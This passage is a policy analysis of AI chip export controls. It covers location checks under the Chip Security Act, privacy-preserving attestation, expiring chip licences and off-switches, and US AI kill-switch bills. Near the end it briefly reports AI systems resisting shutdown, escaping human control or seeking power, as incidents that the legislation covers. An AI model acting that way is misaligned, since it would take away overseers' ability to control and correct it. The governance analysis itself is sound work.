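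Nvidia's decision also introduces monitoring without the Act. A foreign neocloud now has to use a tool designed to send Nvidia far more data than a ping would. This requirement comes from Nvidia's sales policy, which no parliament voted on and which the bill's concession on data-localisation laws does not cover.

### After a failed check

Suppose the Act is in force and a chip in a host state fails its check. The March and June texts, together with powers that Commerce already has, suggest the following sequence:

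1. The company responsible gets a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A faulty router should end the matter here.
2. If the check still fails, the company tells BIS. The March text made this a duty, while the June text lets Commerce decide whether to impose it.
3. BIS investigates. It may verify the chip's owner and location in whatever way it considers appropriate, keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chip.
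4. If someone has broken the rules, the breach counts as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, with that law's penalties.
5. Commerce refuses licences for later shipments to the company or the country. The bill contains no such sanction, and none is necessary, because deciding on licences is already Commerce's job.

The host can end up short of computing power even though no chip is shut down at any stage of this process. Suppose a country has 50,000 American chips and another 50,000 on order. After a network change, 2,000 of the installed chips stop responding to location checks. BIS asks to send inspectors, the host's government refuses on grounds of sovereignty, and BIS withholds the licence for the new order until the government agrees. Every installed chip is still running, but the location checks have given Washington strong leverage in the dispute over inspectors, even though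 it cannot shut the chips down.

Two provisions of the June text would make that easier. Commerce could require different mechanisms from different regions and companies in light of "foreign policy objectives", so one host might only have to send an annual letter while its neighbour has to answer pings. The "destinations of concern" to which chips must not go are the countries under an American arms embargo plus "any other country determined by the Secretary". Washington could therefore add a friendly host to that list, and a record of the host's chips would already exist.

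The United States has this leverage even without location checks. Its ban on H20 sales did not depend on knowing where any H20 was. Location records let Commerce put pressure on one data centre or company and leave the rest of a country alone. They also make a refusal look more respectable, because Commerce can cite a failed check.

For some hosts, the record of location checks could even reduce the pressure. A country suspected of being a smuggling route can currently offer little except assurances, and a record of successful checks would be more convincing. The sponsors built on this idea. The original text anticipated larger and faster shipments to partners whose chips carry the mechanisms, and the June text directs Commerce to recommend looser export rules where justified. Gulf governments have struck a similar bargain, accepting monitoring in exchange for chips. But a good record protects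 a host only against refusals based on diversion. A supplier state that wants concessions on trade or defence can refuse an export licence regardless of the results of the checks.

### Which objections the clause meets

Nvidia's best-known objection, from its 2025 statement against kill switches, is that a built-in control gives attackers a way in. The clause partly addresses this by clarifying that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. The next item does the same for location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. However, the protection for cybersecurity has become slightly weaker. In the July 2025 draft, the clause covered anything that would "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but by June 2026 the wording had changed to "meaningfully undermine". Compulsory location software also gives attackers one more thing to study, even if it cannot disable a chip.

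The clause does not address the industry association's doubts about feasibility. Supporters can better answer those doubts with the list of mechanisms, because a company that cannot make pings work could count its chips by hand if Commerce allowed it. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and it had already found its existing export-control powers insufficient to deal with foreign chips outside the rules. The waiver is a concession to the worry that foreign buyers will go elsewhere, but it would be hard to use because Commerce would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case at least 30 days beforehand.

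Nvidia's claim that smuggling is insignificant would, if true, remove the reason for the bill. The sponsors dispute it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, spoke of espionage, theft and diversion "over and over again", and said exporters need confidence that chips do not reach the Chinese military. Neither side's statement includes a count of smuggled chips. Location checks would help to produce one, which is an argument for them whichever side is right.

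In July 2026 Beijing objected to being cut off from future supply, a different complaint from the one its internet regulator had raised a year earlier. After news that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two companion bills, the Chinese government denounced the American curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This is weak evidence of how much Beijing minds location checks themselves, because the other two bills restrict supply outright. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a part in decisions on exporting AI chips to China, and the version reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office includes an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced ones. The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

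The no-kill-switch clause does not address that kind of complaint. Beijing was objecting to losing access to chips and machines it had not yet bought, while the clause deals with a device inside a chip that the buyer already has.

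## Attestation that hides the workload: what it removes and what it leaves

The checks in the Chip Security Act concern a chip's location. A supplier state, or the parties to a treaty, might also want to know what the chips are doing, such as whether a data centre has stayed within an agreed limit on computing. Most hosts would find this far more intrusive than a location check. Privacy-preserving attestation is meant to prove a stated property, such as compliance with a limit, without revealing the underlying data. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) hope that such reports could cover the amount of computing, the data and the training methods that a developer used. They also warn that careless designs would give governments a new means of surveillance.

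Four methods could hide a workload in this way. They differ in what they hide and how close they are to working on AI chips.

### Proving a property of the software

Ordinary attestation compares a program's fingerprint with a list of approved ones. As Imamura (2026) recounts in *Attestable Audit*, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble pointed out in 2004 that a fingerprint is only an identifier. It shows that a certain program is running, but not that the program lacks a backdoor or respects a limit. If the program is secret, the verifier has to take the developer's word for the rest. Property-based attestation proves a statement about the program instead, and Imamura's version does so without showing the verifier any code:

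1. The developer loads the source code into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. A build program there compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the fingerprint of the source to the fingerprint of the finished program.
2. In another sealed area, an audit program tests the same source code and signs a certificate linking its fingerprint to the results.
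3. The machine that runs the finished program attests the program's fingerprint in the usual way.
4. The verifier checks that the fingerprints in the attestation and the two certificates match.

The verifier learns the fingerprints, the audit's settings and its results. For a computing limit, the secret code might be the software that reads a chip's meter and adds up the total.

The host still has to trust the company that made the sealed hardware and issued its certificates. It also has to trust the build and audit programs, so Imamura requires both to be open to public inspection. The foreign verifier risks receiving forged attestations, because an attack called TEE.fail extracts the keys that sign them from current sealed hardware with equipment costing under $1,000. Since the host has the machines, Imamura would advise running the build and the audit at a neutral third party, such as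 a cloud company. Few large cloud companies would count as neutral in a dispute between the United States and a host state.

Imamura's prototype only runs a security scanner on Python scripts. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) goes much further with AI workloads. Its system runs on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and attests properties of training, fine-tuning, evaluation and chat sessions. It slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent. To check the evidence, the verifier consults authorities such as Intel and Nvidia.

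Both designs assume that the machine's users may cheat and that the chip vendor will not. A host state that fears its supplier has the opposite concern. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude denial of service from their threat model, so their formal security analysis does not cover a cut-off.

### Hiding which chip is answering

Direct anonymous attestation hides the chip's identity. Cryptographers designed it for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip in personal computers, and Brickell and Li extended it at Intel in *Enhanced Privacy ID* (2007). An issuer, which for AI chips would presumably be the vendor, creates one public key for a group of chips. Each chip then obtains its own private membership key. The issuer knows which chip is joining but does not learn its key. A verifier who checks a signature against the group's public key learns only that some member of the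 group made it.

In outline, each signature contains two numbers, B and K = B^f, where f is the chip's secret. It is infeasible to work back from K to f. If the chip chooses a new random B each time, nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. If B depends on the verifier's name, the chip always gives that verifier the same K, which serves as a pseudonym.

Complete anonymity would be a mistake when enforcing a computing limit, because one idle chip could sign 10,000 answers reporting compliance while the other 9,999 chips broke the limit. One possible remedy is for all the chips to use the same value of B and change it every hour. The verifier could then count 10,000 different pseudonyms each hour but could not track any chip from one hour to the next.

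Brickell and Li added a way to expel a member without identifying it. The revocation manager takes the pair B′ and K′ from a suspect signature and publishes it on a list. From then on, every chip must prove, without revealing its secret f, that B′^f differs from K′. The chip that made the suspect signature cannot do this. That chip can see that it is on the list, but nobody else learns which chip it is.

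The host has to trust the issuer to admit its chips and to define the groups fairly. In Brickell and Li's example of an electronic driving licence, the card hides its holder's identity but reveals which group of licences it belongs to. A group of "chips sold to Malaysia" would similarly hide each chip's identity but reveal the country. The chip's internet address could also reveal the country.

Manufacturers have built this method into millions of chips, but its use is declining. Intel closed its attestation service for Enhanced Privacy ID on 2 April 2025. Its secure enclaves now support only conventional signatures, though customers can run that attestation on their own premises. Nvidia's attestation uses certificates that identify each GPU.

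### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To prove something about an AI workload, the operator first rewrites the computation as equations in whole-number arithmetic. The model, the data and every intermediate result are private inputs. The operator commits to them with short fingerprints, so it cannot change them later, and then answers random challenges. If the equations did not hold, it could pass only by luck. The sumcheck protocol, a common technique, reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n rounds of questions, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

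Such a proof appeals to a host because it rests on mathematics and requires no trust in a chip vendor, but it is slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes seconds at most, while producing one for a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, the same hardware would take about 19 years to prove a week's work.

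The time needed to prove inference, the everyday use of a finished model, is falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That is about 0.02 seconds a token, against 0.39 for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the two tests used different hardware and settings. Training is harder to prove. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often randomised and dependent on every earlier step. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the verifier needs to know which procedure it is checking.

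A limit on computing is also hard to verify, because a proof about one training run does not show that the chips did nothing else. To prove that it stayed within the limit, the operator needs a reliable count of everything each chip did. If a meter in the chip signed its readings, a zero-knowledge proof would only have to show that the signed readings stay under the limit, which is far easier than proving the training itself. But the host and the verifier would both have to trust the meter, and therefore the company that designed it.

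No such meter can yet withstand cheating, so for a computing limit, the privacy techniques are more advanced than the measurement they would protect. The H100 counts its operations, but Ansari notes that the counters were built for debugging and that firmware can access them. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and four more years for chips with it to spread widely enough.

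### A verifier on the host's own soil

The host could also keep the verifier inside its borders and let only the verdict leave the country. Nvidia already sells parts of such an arrangement, but its "local" verifier, which compares the values on the operator's machine, still fetches reference values and certificate records from Nvidia's cloud. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, found that the verifier requests reference files by driver and firmware version and checks each certificate with Nvidia. The company could therefore still infer when a machine is attesting and what software it runs.

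Trust Outpost, the on-premises product, avoids these calls, but Nvidia's (2026) terms for confidential computing still require commercial customers to keep records of their use for three years. Nvidia or an independent auditor may inspect those records, normally no more than once a year.

A more ambitious version, still only a proposal in 2026, would check the workload itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors re-run part of a declared workload. Only the answer to the agreed question, such as whether the declaration was correct, would leave the building. The foreign verifier would learn very little, but the host would have to hand over enough information to repeat the work. The paper warns that in some circumstances this information could be among a government's most sensitive secrets,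 comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The host would also have to trust everyone with access to the building, and the foreign party would have to trust that the host had not rigged the machines.

### Ten thousand chips and one limit

Suppose a host state has 10,000 chips and has agreed that none will perform more than 10^18 operations in any hour. Each chip has a trustworthy meter and proves every hour that it kept the limit. If all 240,000 proofs in a day are valid, the foreign verifier knows that the site performed at most 2.4 × 10^23 operations that day. At that rate, training a model up to the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would take at least 42 days.

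The host could report in three ways.

| | Full logs | Yes or no from each chip | One verdict a day for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values sent each day | 8.64 billion, if each chip logs ten readings a second | 240,000 | 1 |
| Kind of work | Often possible to infer | Hidden, unless failures form a pattern | Hidden |
| Number of active chips | Visible | Visible from the number of answers | Hidden, unless the verdict states it |
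| Chips switched off | Visible to the second | Visible to the hour | Hidden |
| A breach of the limit | Which chip, when and by how much | Which chip and in which hour | Only that the site failed that day |

A day's 240,000 answers contain only roughly 340 bytes of information if one answer in a thousand, at random, is a no, because each answer then carries about 0.011 bits. Nearly all the useful information is in the failures and the gaps. If 512 chips fail in the same hour, the verifier can guess that a single job was using 512 chips. If 800 stop answering every Friday, it has probably found the maintenance schedule, and if 2,000 new ones start answering, the site has grown. Hourly pseudonyms would hide which chips these were, but the verifier could still count them.

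Response times can also leak information about the workload. If a busy chip takes longer to produce its proof, a late answer suggests heavy use. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found a related effect inside Nvidia's own protected mode, where transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less. That leak helps someone who controls the machine, but not a remote verifier. The host can largely hide timing differences from a remote verifier by sending every answer at a fixed time, such as ten minutes past the hour.

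A more serious leak arises if the verifier can change the limit. If the chip must report whether its total was below any limit the verifier chooses, the verifier can soon work out the total, because each answer can halve the range of possible values. Twenty answers about the same hour would narrow that range to about a millionth of its original size. The host therefore has to insist that the limit stay fixed or change only with its consent.

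The single daily verdict avoids most of these leaks but introduces false alarms. If an honest chip wrongly fails one hourly check in a million, the probability that all 240,000 daily checks pass is 0.999999^240,000, or about 79 per cent, so an innocent site would fail on about 78 days a year. Allowing up to three failures a day would reduce this to about one false alarm in 24 years, but would let three chips break the limit for an hour each day. That seems a small concession. A host therefore has reason to negotiate the tolerance as well as the encryption.

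### Why the power to stop survives

Now suppose that each chip also runs only if it has a valid token, which the supplier signs whenever it accepts the chip's proof. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier check the chip without reading its full logs, but the supplier can still stop the chip by not signing, no matter how good the proof is or how little it reveals.

The chip cannot detect why a token is missing. Its operator may have broken the limit, the supplier's server may have failed, or a government may have ordered the supplier to stop signing. The supplier has power over the chip because the chip needs a fresh signature from abroad. If the chip compared its own meter reading with a fixed limit and needed no signature, the supplier could not stop it by withholding one.

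Nvidia's products already support a rule of this kind for AI models, though not for chips. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes how a company can run its model on someone else's machines without the operator seeing the model or the users' prompts. The model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after the machine passes attestation. The model's provider sets the conditions for release, according to Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

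This gives good privacy and a limited power to refuse. In Nvidia's description, the key service is on the operator's premises, so the provider may have difficulty reversing its decision after loading the key. Nvidia also says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a refusal would take effect only at the next restart. It would also stop only one model, and the chip could still run others. For the chip itself, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the user decides, after the verifier reports, whether to put the GPU into its "ready" state.

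### The powers that remain

Even perfectly private attestation would leave a supplier with four ways to interfere. The damage each could do depends on whether anything in the host state needs a successful attestation to run.

The supplier issues certificates and can revoke them, but at present revocation amounts to a warning. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using and replace a GPU whose certificate has been revoked, but it doesn't suggest that the GPU turns itself off. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which produces a warning message. In Imamura's scheme, revoking a version of the sealed hardware's firmware invalidates every certificate issued under it. Developers would have to repeat the build and the audit on updated machines, and if the rebuilt program had a different fingerprint, they would have to reinstall it everywhere. Because a vendor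 has good security reasons to revoke firmware, a host would find it hard to show that a revocation was political.

Signed firmware gives the supplier deeper control, because the meter and the proving software depend on it. A proof produced under today's firmware does not prevent the supplier from issuing an update that changes how the meter counts. The host can inspect an update before installing it only if the supplier provides the source code and a way to check that the signed version matches it.

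Whoever chooses the property can also change it. Imamura advises verifiers to prescribe the tests they require, since a developer could otherwise run many audits and show only the favourable ones. This is sensible, but it also lets the verifier prescribe harder tests later. In the example, cutting the limit from 10^18 to 10^17 operations would remove 90 per cent of the site's permitted computing without revealing anything about the workload. The property could also be a location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location attestation could allow companies to keep selling to third countries, by offering a way to find diverted chips and deactivate them in countries under export controls. A chip that proves only that it is outside the prohibited countries reveals almost nothing, yet adding a country to the list could stop every chip there.

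Finally, the supplier can refuse attestation requests. The clearest case is Intel's closure of its anonymous attestation service. The closure wasn't hostile, since many of the products that relied on the service had reached the end of their support and Intel recommended alternatives. But the service's strong privacy didn't give users a right to keep using it. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require access keys from 15 August 2025 and that requests without one would become much slower. Customers need an Nvidia account to get a key, so the company can refuse a particular customer and link each request to a name.

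Even without a dispute, a foreign supplier can disrupt an ordinary company that depends on it by forgetting to renew a certificate. In 2025 Jun Kimura, of the company Datachain, asked on Intel's forum whether Intel would replace a signing certificate due to expire on 21 May. Datachain's system required valid certificates at all times. Intel issued a new one the day it replied, and everything kept working.

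### One chip or a whole country

Anonymity offers some protection against being cut off. Applying this to host states is an inference from how Brickell and Li's scheme works, since they wrote about computers and driving licences, not embargoes.

Suppose a supplier wants to stop 500 chips belonging to the host's defence ministry, but they are part of an anonymous group of 10,000, so it cannot tell which requests are the ministry's. If it refuses 5 per cent of requests at random, it will stop about 25 of the ministry's chips and 475 others. To be sure of stopping all 500, it has to refuse the whole group, which halts 19 other chips for every ministry chip. If those others belong to banks, hospitals and the supplier's best customers, it may well decide not to refuse them.

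This works only against a supplier that wants to spare the other chips. In a quarrel with the host state as a whole, a supplier may be willing to stop all 10,000. It can find them through their internet addresses, the customer's account or the membership of the group, without identifying any individual chip. A daily verdict for the whole site also hides individual chips from the supplier, so any penalty falls on the entire site.

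Groups that mix chips from many countries would protect a host better, since the supplier could not cut off one country without harming others. But such groups would defeat the purpose of export controls, which is to treat countries differently. They would also make the Chip Security Act's pings useless for tracing a particular chip, because the pings rely on the chip's identity. A supplier state that has just demanded location checks is unlikely to agree to mixed groups.

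Anonymity also doesn't protect a chip from being excluded once it has given a suspicious answer. Brickell and Li's revocation method lets the supplier exclude the chip that made a particular signature without learning which chip it was. Anonymity protects a user who follows the rules from being singled out by name, but it may not protect one whose meter malfunctions.

Private attestation might still make a cut-off less likely by removing a reason for one. O'Gara and colleagues argue that regulators who were confident about how chips were being used would have less need to keep them out of certain countries. They concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls, and think it more feasible to prevent controls from spreading to more countries. This could help a host that the supplier state suspects of training forbidden models or passing chips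 to China, but it would not help one whose dispute with the supplier state is about tariffs.

### Contesting a verdict

A verdict that hides the host's workload can also be harder for the host to challenge. If a supplier has full logs and claims that the host broke the limit at a particular time, the host can point to the reading from that time and argue that the meter was faulty. If the only message to leave the country was "fail", the host has to accept the accusation or reveal some of the information the scheme was meant to protect, and a supplier looking for a pretext might welcome either.

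Anyone can check a valid zero-knowledge proof, so a host can use one to show an ally or a court that the supplier refused a token without good cause. But if no proof arrives, no one can tell from its absence whether a rule was broken or a computer crashed. Similarly, if a chip abandons the exchange for an anonymous group signature, the verifier cannot tell whether the chip was never a group member or is on the revocation list.

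A verifier on the host's soil offers the best chance of a useful argument if it keeps the detailed readings after sending its verdict. The host's engineers can then find out which of the 10,000 chips failed and why. They can show an inspector the readings from that chip for the hour in question and keep the day's other 239,999 sets of hourly readings private.

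## Chips that stop when a licence expires

The Chip Security Act would let a supplier state find a chip abroad but not stop it. Under offline licensing, the scheme behind the expiring licences described earlier, an authority can stop a chip by not renewing its licence, even if it knows nothing about the work the chip is doing. "Offline" means that the chip needs no constant connection to the authority. Its owner can request a licence by email and carry it into an isolated data centre on a memory stick.

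### From request to expiry

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, has published two detailed designs. The later one, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), works like this:

1. When the chip starts up, its allowance is zero and it can do no useful work. It generates a nonce, here a random number 128 bits long.
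2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority, which decides whether this owner may use the chip.
3. If the answer is yes, the authority signs a licence that fits only that nonce and is good for a set amount of work.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the chip stops until the owner obtains another licence.

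The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

Petrie prefers expiry to a stop command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Expiry needs no incoming command, so a host state cannot prevent it by isolating a data centre.

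### Three designs

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), puts the check in the chip's firmware. The basic version needs no nonce. Each licence is for one specific chip and carries a serial number, and the chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of the last one it used. The sample licence permits 10^15 clock cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

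In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 per cent of its performance instead of halting. O'Gara and colleagues say such a chip could meter its arithmetic, memory traffic, energy use or some combination of these, and could slow one function without slowing the others.

| | Firmware design (2024) | RAND's version (2024) | Embedded off-switches (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In the chip's signed firmware | In the chip, using its usage meters | In thousands of small blocks across the chip |
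| At expiry | The chip halts | The chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance | Each block halts the circuit it controls, so the chip fails |
| Extra hardware | None, if the chip has security features like the H100's | Logic linking existing counters to a licence | Under 40,000 transistors a block; 10,000 blocks take about 0.5 per cent of an H100 |
| Readiness | Petrie's estimate: prototype in three months, sturdier version in six, in use within a year | Similar to a licensing product Intel already sells, but not built for AI chips | Only for future chips, so years away |

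The embedded blocks take up little space. Ten thousand of them need 400 million transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add protection against physical attack, but doubling that number would still use only 1 per cent of the chip. With so many blocks, anyone trying to bypass a chip's licence would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari judges that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one by one, so a host state should not rely on tampering to keep its chips running after a licence expires.

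The firmware design matters more to today's hosts because it could reach chips they already own. Petrie proposes delivering it as an update, and suggests that governments compel owners to install it if they can. Otherwise, the supplier could use the leverage it already has by making the update a condition of the warranty, or the US government could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. Once the owner installs the update, rollback protection prevents the chip from returning to older firmware.

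Parts of this have commercial precedents. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, which Petrie considers harder than licensing because the chip had to recognise a particular kind of work. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions. But a customer who stops paying for an extra function loses much less than a country whose chips stop altogether.

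Petrie's one-year estimate was a forecast of engineering effort, and he warned that it was rough. Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, give a more cautious view. His scale has four levels:

- "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist.
- "Near-term" means that engineers have work to do but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means plausible but without a working prototype.
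- "Speculative" means a concept with no clear route to implementation.

Ansari rates embedded off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D". Ansari rates licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as "near-term", but not licensing that could withstand a hostile state. Software that locates chips is also rated "near-term". On these ratings, supplier states are closer to being able to find chips abroad than to stop them securely.

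### What the authority needs to know

The owner can request a licence without disclosing the model, the data or the kind of work. In the firmware design, the authority needs only the chip's identity, though it can also estimate how much the chip runs from the rate of renewal. The owner of 10,000 chips on 30-day licences would send 10,000 short requests a month, compared with 7.2 million for the hourly proofs of compliance in the earlier example.

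The authority may want more information, because it has to distinguish an approved owner from a thief. Petrie would allow it to ask about the chip's owner, purpose and location. Anonymous signatures could hide even the chip's identity, though they would make it harder to refuse a licence to a stolen chip. The authority therefore decides how much it learns when it writes the application form, but its power to stop the chip is part of the design.

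Petrie argues that owners would probably prefer licences to a system that gave regulators remote access to their chips. This argument is convincing for a company guarding trade secrets, but it does not address a ministry's fear of being cut off.

### Ten thousand chips when renewal ends

Suppose a host state has 10,000 chips in constant use, each with a licence that covers 30 days of operation, and the authority stops renewing the licences on 1 March.

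If the renewal dates are evenly staggered, about 333 chips stop each day. The number still running after d days is

10,000 × (1 − d/30)

so 5,000 are running after 15 days and none after 30. If instead every licence runs out on 20 March, all 10,000 chips work normally until that day and then stop together. Under RAND's scheme they would go on running at 1 per cent, which gives the whole site the output of 100 ordinary chips.

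If licences expire on staggered dates, the host has 150,000 chip-days of work left whenever renewal ends (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). If they all expire on the same date, the average is the same, but the amount ranges from almost nothing to 300,000 chip-days, depending on how recently the licences were renewed. The authority chooses when to stop renewing, so a hostile one would stop the day before the shared expiry date.

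Staggering renewal dates has a drawback for very large jobs. A training run that needs 8,000 chips at once would have to stop after six days, when the licences on 2,000 chips have expired. A service that answers customers' questions could shrink gradually and keep its most important users. Whoever plans the renewal dates for a national data centre therefore also decides which work would survive longest.

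The host gains time if each licence lasts longer or if it holds unused ones in reserve. With staggered dates, the figures are:

| Licence terms | All chips running for | Half stopped after | All stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | No time | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 30 days | No time | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days, plus two spare licences per chip | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| One year | No time | About 6 months | 1 year |

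With one-year licences, the site loses 27 chips a day at first, which is barely noticeable at this scale. With two spares, it loses nothing for two months. Either arrangement would give diplomats time to settle a dispute and operators time to move urgent work elsewhere. A month is probably too short to buy and install a replacement fleet.

A host with spare licences can also ration them. Two spares for each of 10,000 chips add up to 600,000 chip-days, enough to run 2,000 chips for 300 days if the rest stay switched off. The host would have to plan carefully, because in the firmware design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence.

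The embedded design prevents a stock of this kind, because each licence works only with the chip's current nonce. Any extra allowance would have to be stored in the running chip and would be lost when the power went off. But the design counts operations rather than clock cycles, so a 30-day allowance would last 150 days on a chip that stayed on but did a fifth of its usual work.

Petrie treats stockpiling licences as an attack on the system. He proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving attestation that the owner has used its old ones, which would bring back some of the observation that licensing could otherwise avoid. The regulator's worry is reasonable, because a reserve that keeps an honest host's chips running for 60 days would do the same for a thief who takes the chips and their licence files. A scheme meant to catch smugglers will therefore tend towards short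 licence terms, even though a host that fears a cut-off will want long ones.

A hardware limit on existing chips might help the host. The safest way to record used licences is in memory that the chip can write only once. Petrie guesses that a current chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If a chip had 100, used one for each licence and stayed in service for five years, each licence would have to last 18 days on average. Daily licences would need nearly 2,000 bits, which designers could provide on a new chip.

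Unless the contract fixes the length of the term, the authority sets it when writing the permitted amount into each licence. It could cut the term from 30 days to seven as a warning, without stopping any chips. A contract that promises renewal but does not fix the term gives the host very little security. The authority could also explain away a late renewal more easily than a stop command, by blaming a backlog.

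### Losing the authority by accident

Chips can be cut off without anyone deciding to withhold their licences. Petrie's table of threats outside the chip includes the destruction of every copy of the signing key, after which no one could issue another valid licence and the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, storing them in protected hardware and strictly controlling who can enter the buildings. More copies make the key harder to lose but easier to steal, and anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences.

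A host could recover more easily under the firmware design than under the embedded design. The embedded design fixes the public key in the circuits, so a replacement authority with a new key could not help. The firmware design stores the key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could issue an update with a new key if it still existed and was willing.

In case the network link breaks, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as a fallback. This works only while the chips have electricity, because every chip in the embedded design restarts with an allowance of zero. Even a short power cut would cancel the remaining days, and an earthquake or a storm could easily cut both the power and the link. Even with the link working, the authority would have to sign ten million licences to restart 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each. Computers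 can do that quickly, but the data centre cannot do any work until they have finished.

An authority can also close, as happened during the US federal government's 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025. If an American office had been issuing the 30-day licences in the example and had closed for that time, all 10,000 chips would have stopped before it reopened. Two spare licences per chip would have covered the whole period.

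Petrie's security goals for the embedded design include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, but he leaves who should authorise chips, and how, outside the paper's scope. The safeguards deal with outsiders who interfere with the system, but a host state mainly worries about a decision by the authority itself.

### The case for licences and the sovereignty objection

The proposers want licences mainly because location checks and inspections can only detect a problem. If smugglers move a chip to a prohibited country and disconnect it, the supplier state may learn that it is missing but cannot do anything about it. A licensed chip would still stop working when its licence expired, and its new owner would have to lie to the regulator to keep it running. An inspector who found chips missing from a data centre could also get those chips' licences withheld.

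They also have emergencies in mind. Petrie imagines an AI developer discovering that a common way of training models produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. Governments might then want to stop such training quickly, including in places they cannot inspect. O'Gara and colleagues add that if rivals know that chips cannot run without permission, they have less reason to suspect each other of breaking an agreement.

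Petrie suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A country that can get no advanced chips loses little by accepting ones that may stop. Accepting them is much worse for a country that can already buy chips freely, because it would give the supplier state a new power to stop chips after delivery. In the earlier dispute over inspectors, Washington could withhold 50,000 chips on order, and licences would also let it threaten to stop the 50,000 already running.

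*U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, by Castro (2024), raised this objection soon after the first think-tank proposals. Castro warned that the mechanisms would make American chips more expensive and less competitive, and that users at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their chips unilaterally. This fear could do commercial damage even if no government ever refused a licence, because buyers have to consider what a future administration might do.

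Ansari is harsher, rating remote disablement as politically "speculative", the lowest level on his scale, because of the objection described earlier. He contrasts such a power with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad. The comparison is a good one because supporters of chip controls often cite the agency as their model.

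His rating is still one researcher's judgement, made on a scale designed for technology and not based on a survey of what governments would accept. Governments might accept a licence in an emergency or in return for chips they badly wanted. The rating also does not apply equally to every arrangement. Ansari notes proposals to require the agreement of several governments, which would weaken the objection that one state holds all the power, but nobody has worked them out in detail.

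### The American kill-switch bills

In the second half of 2026, American politicians proposed several "AI kill switches". The bills are mainly about AI models that behave dangerously, although the name sounds like the kind of device that host states fear.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the most detailed one on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

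- It operates an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example as an online service.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Serious incidents include a system resisting shutdown, escaping human control, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

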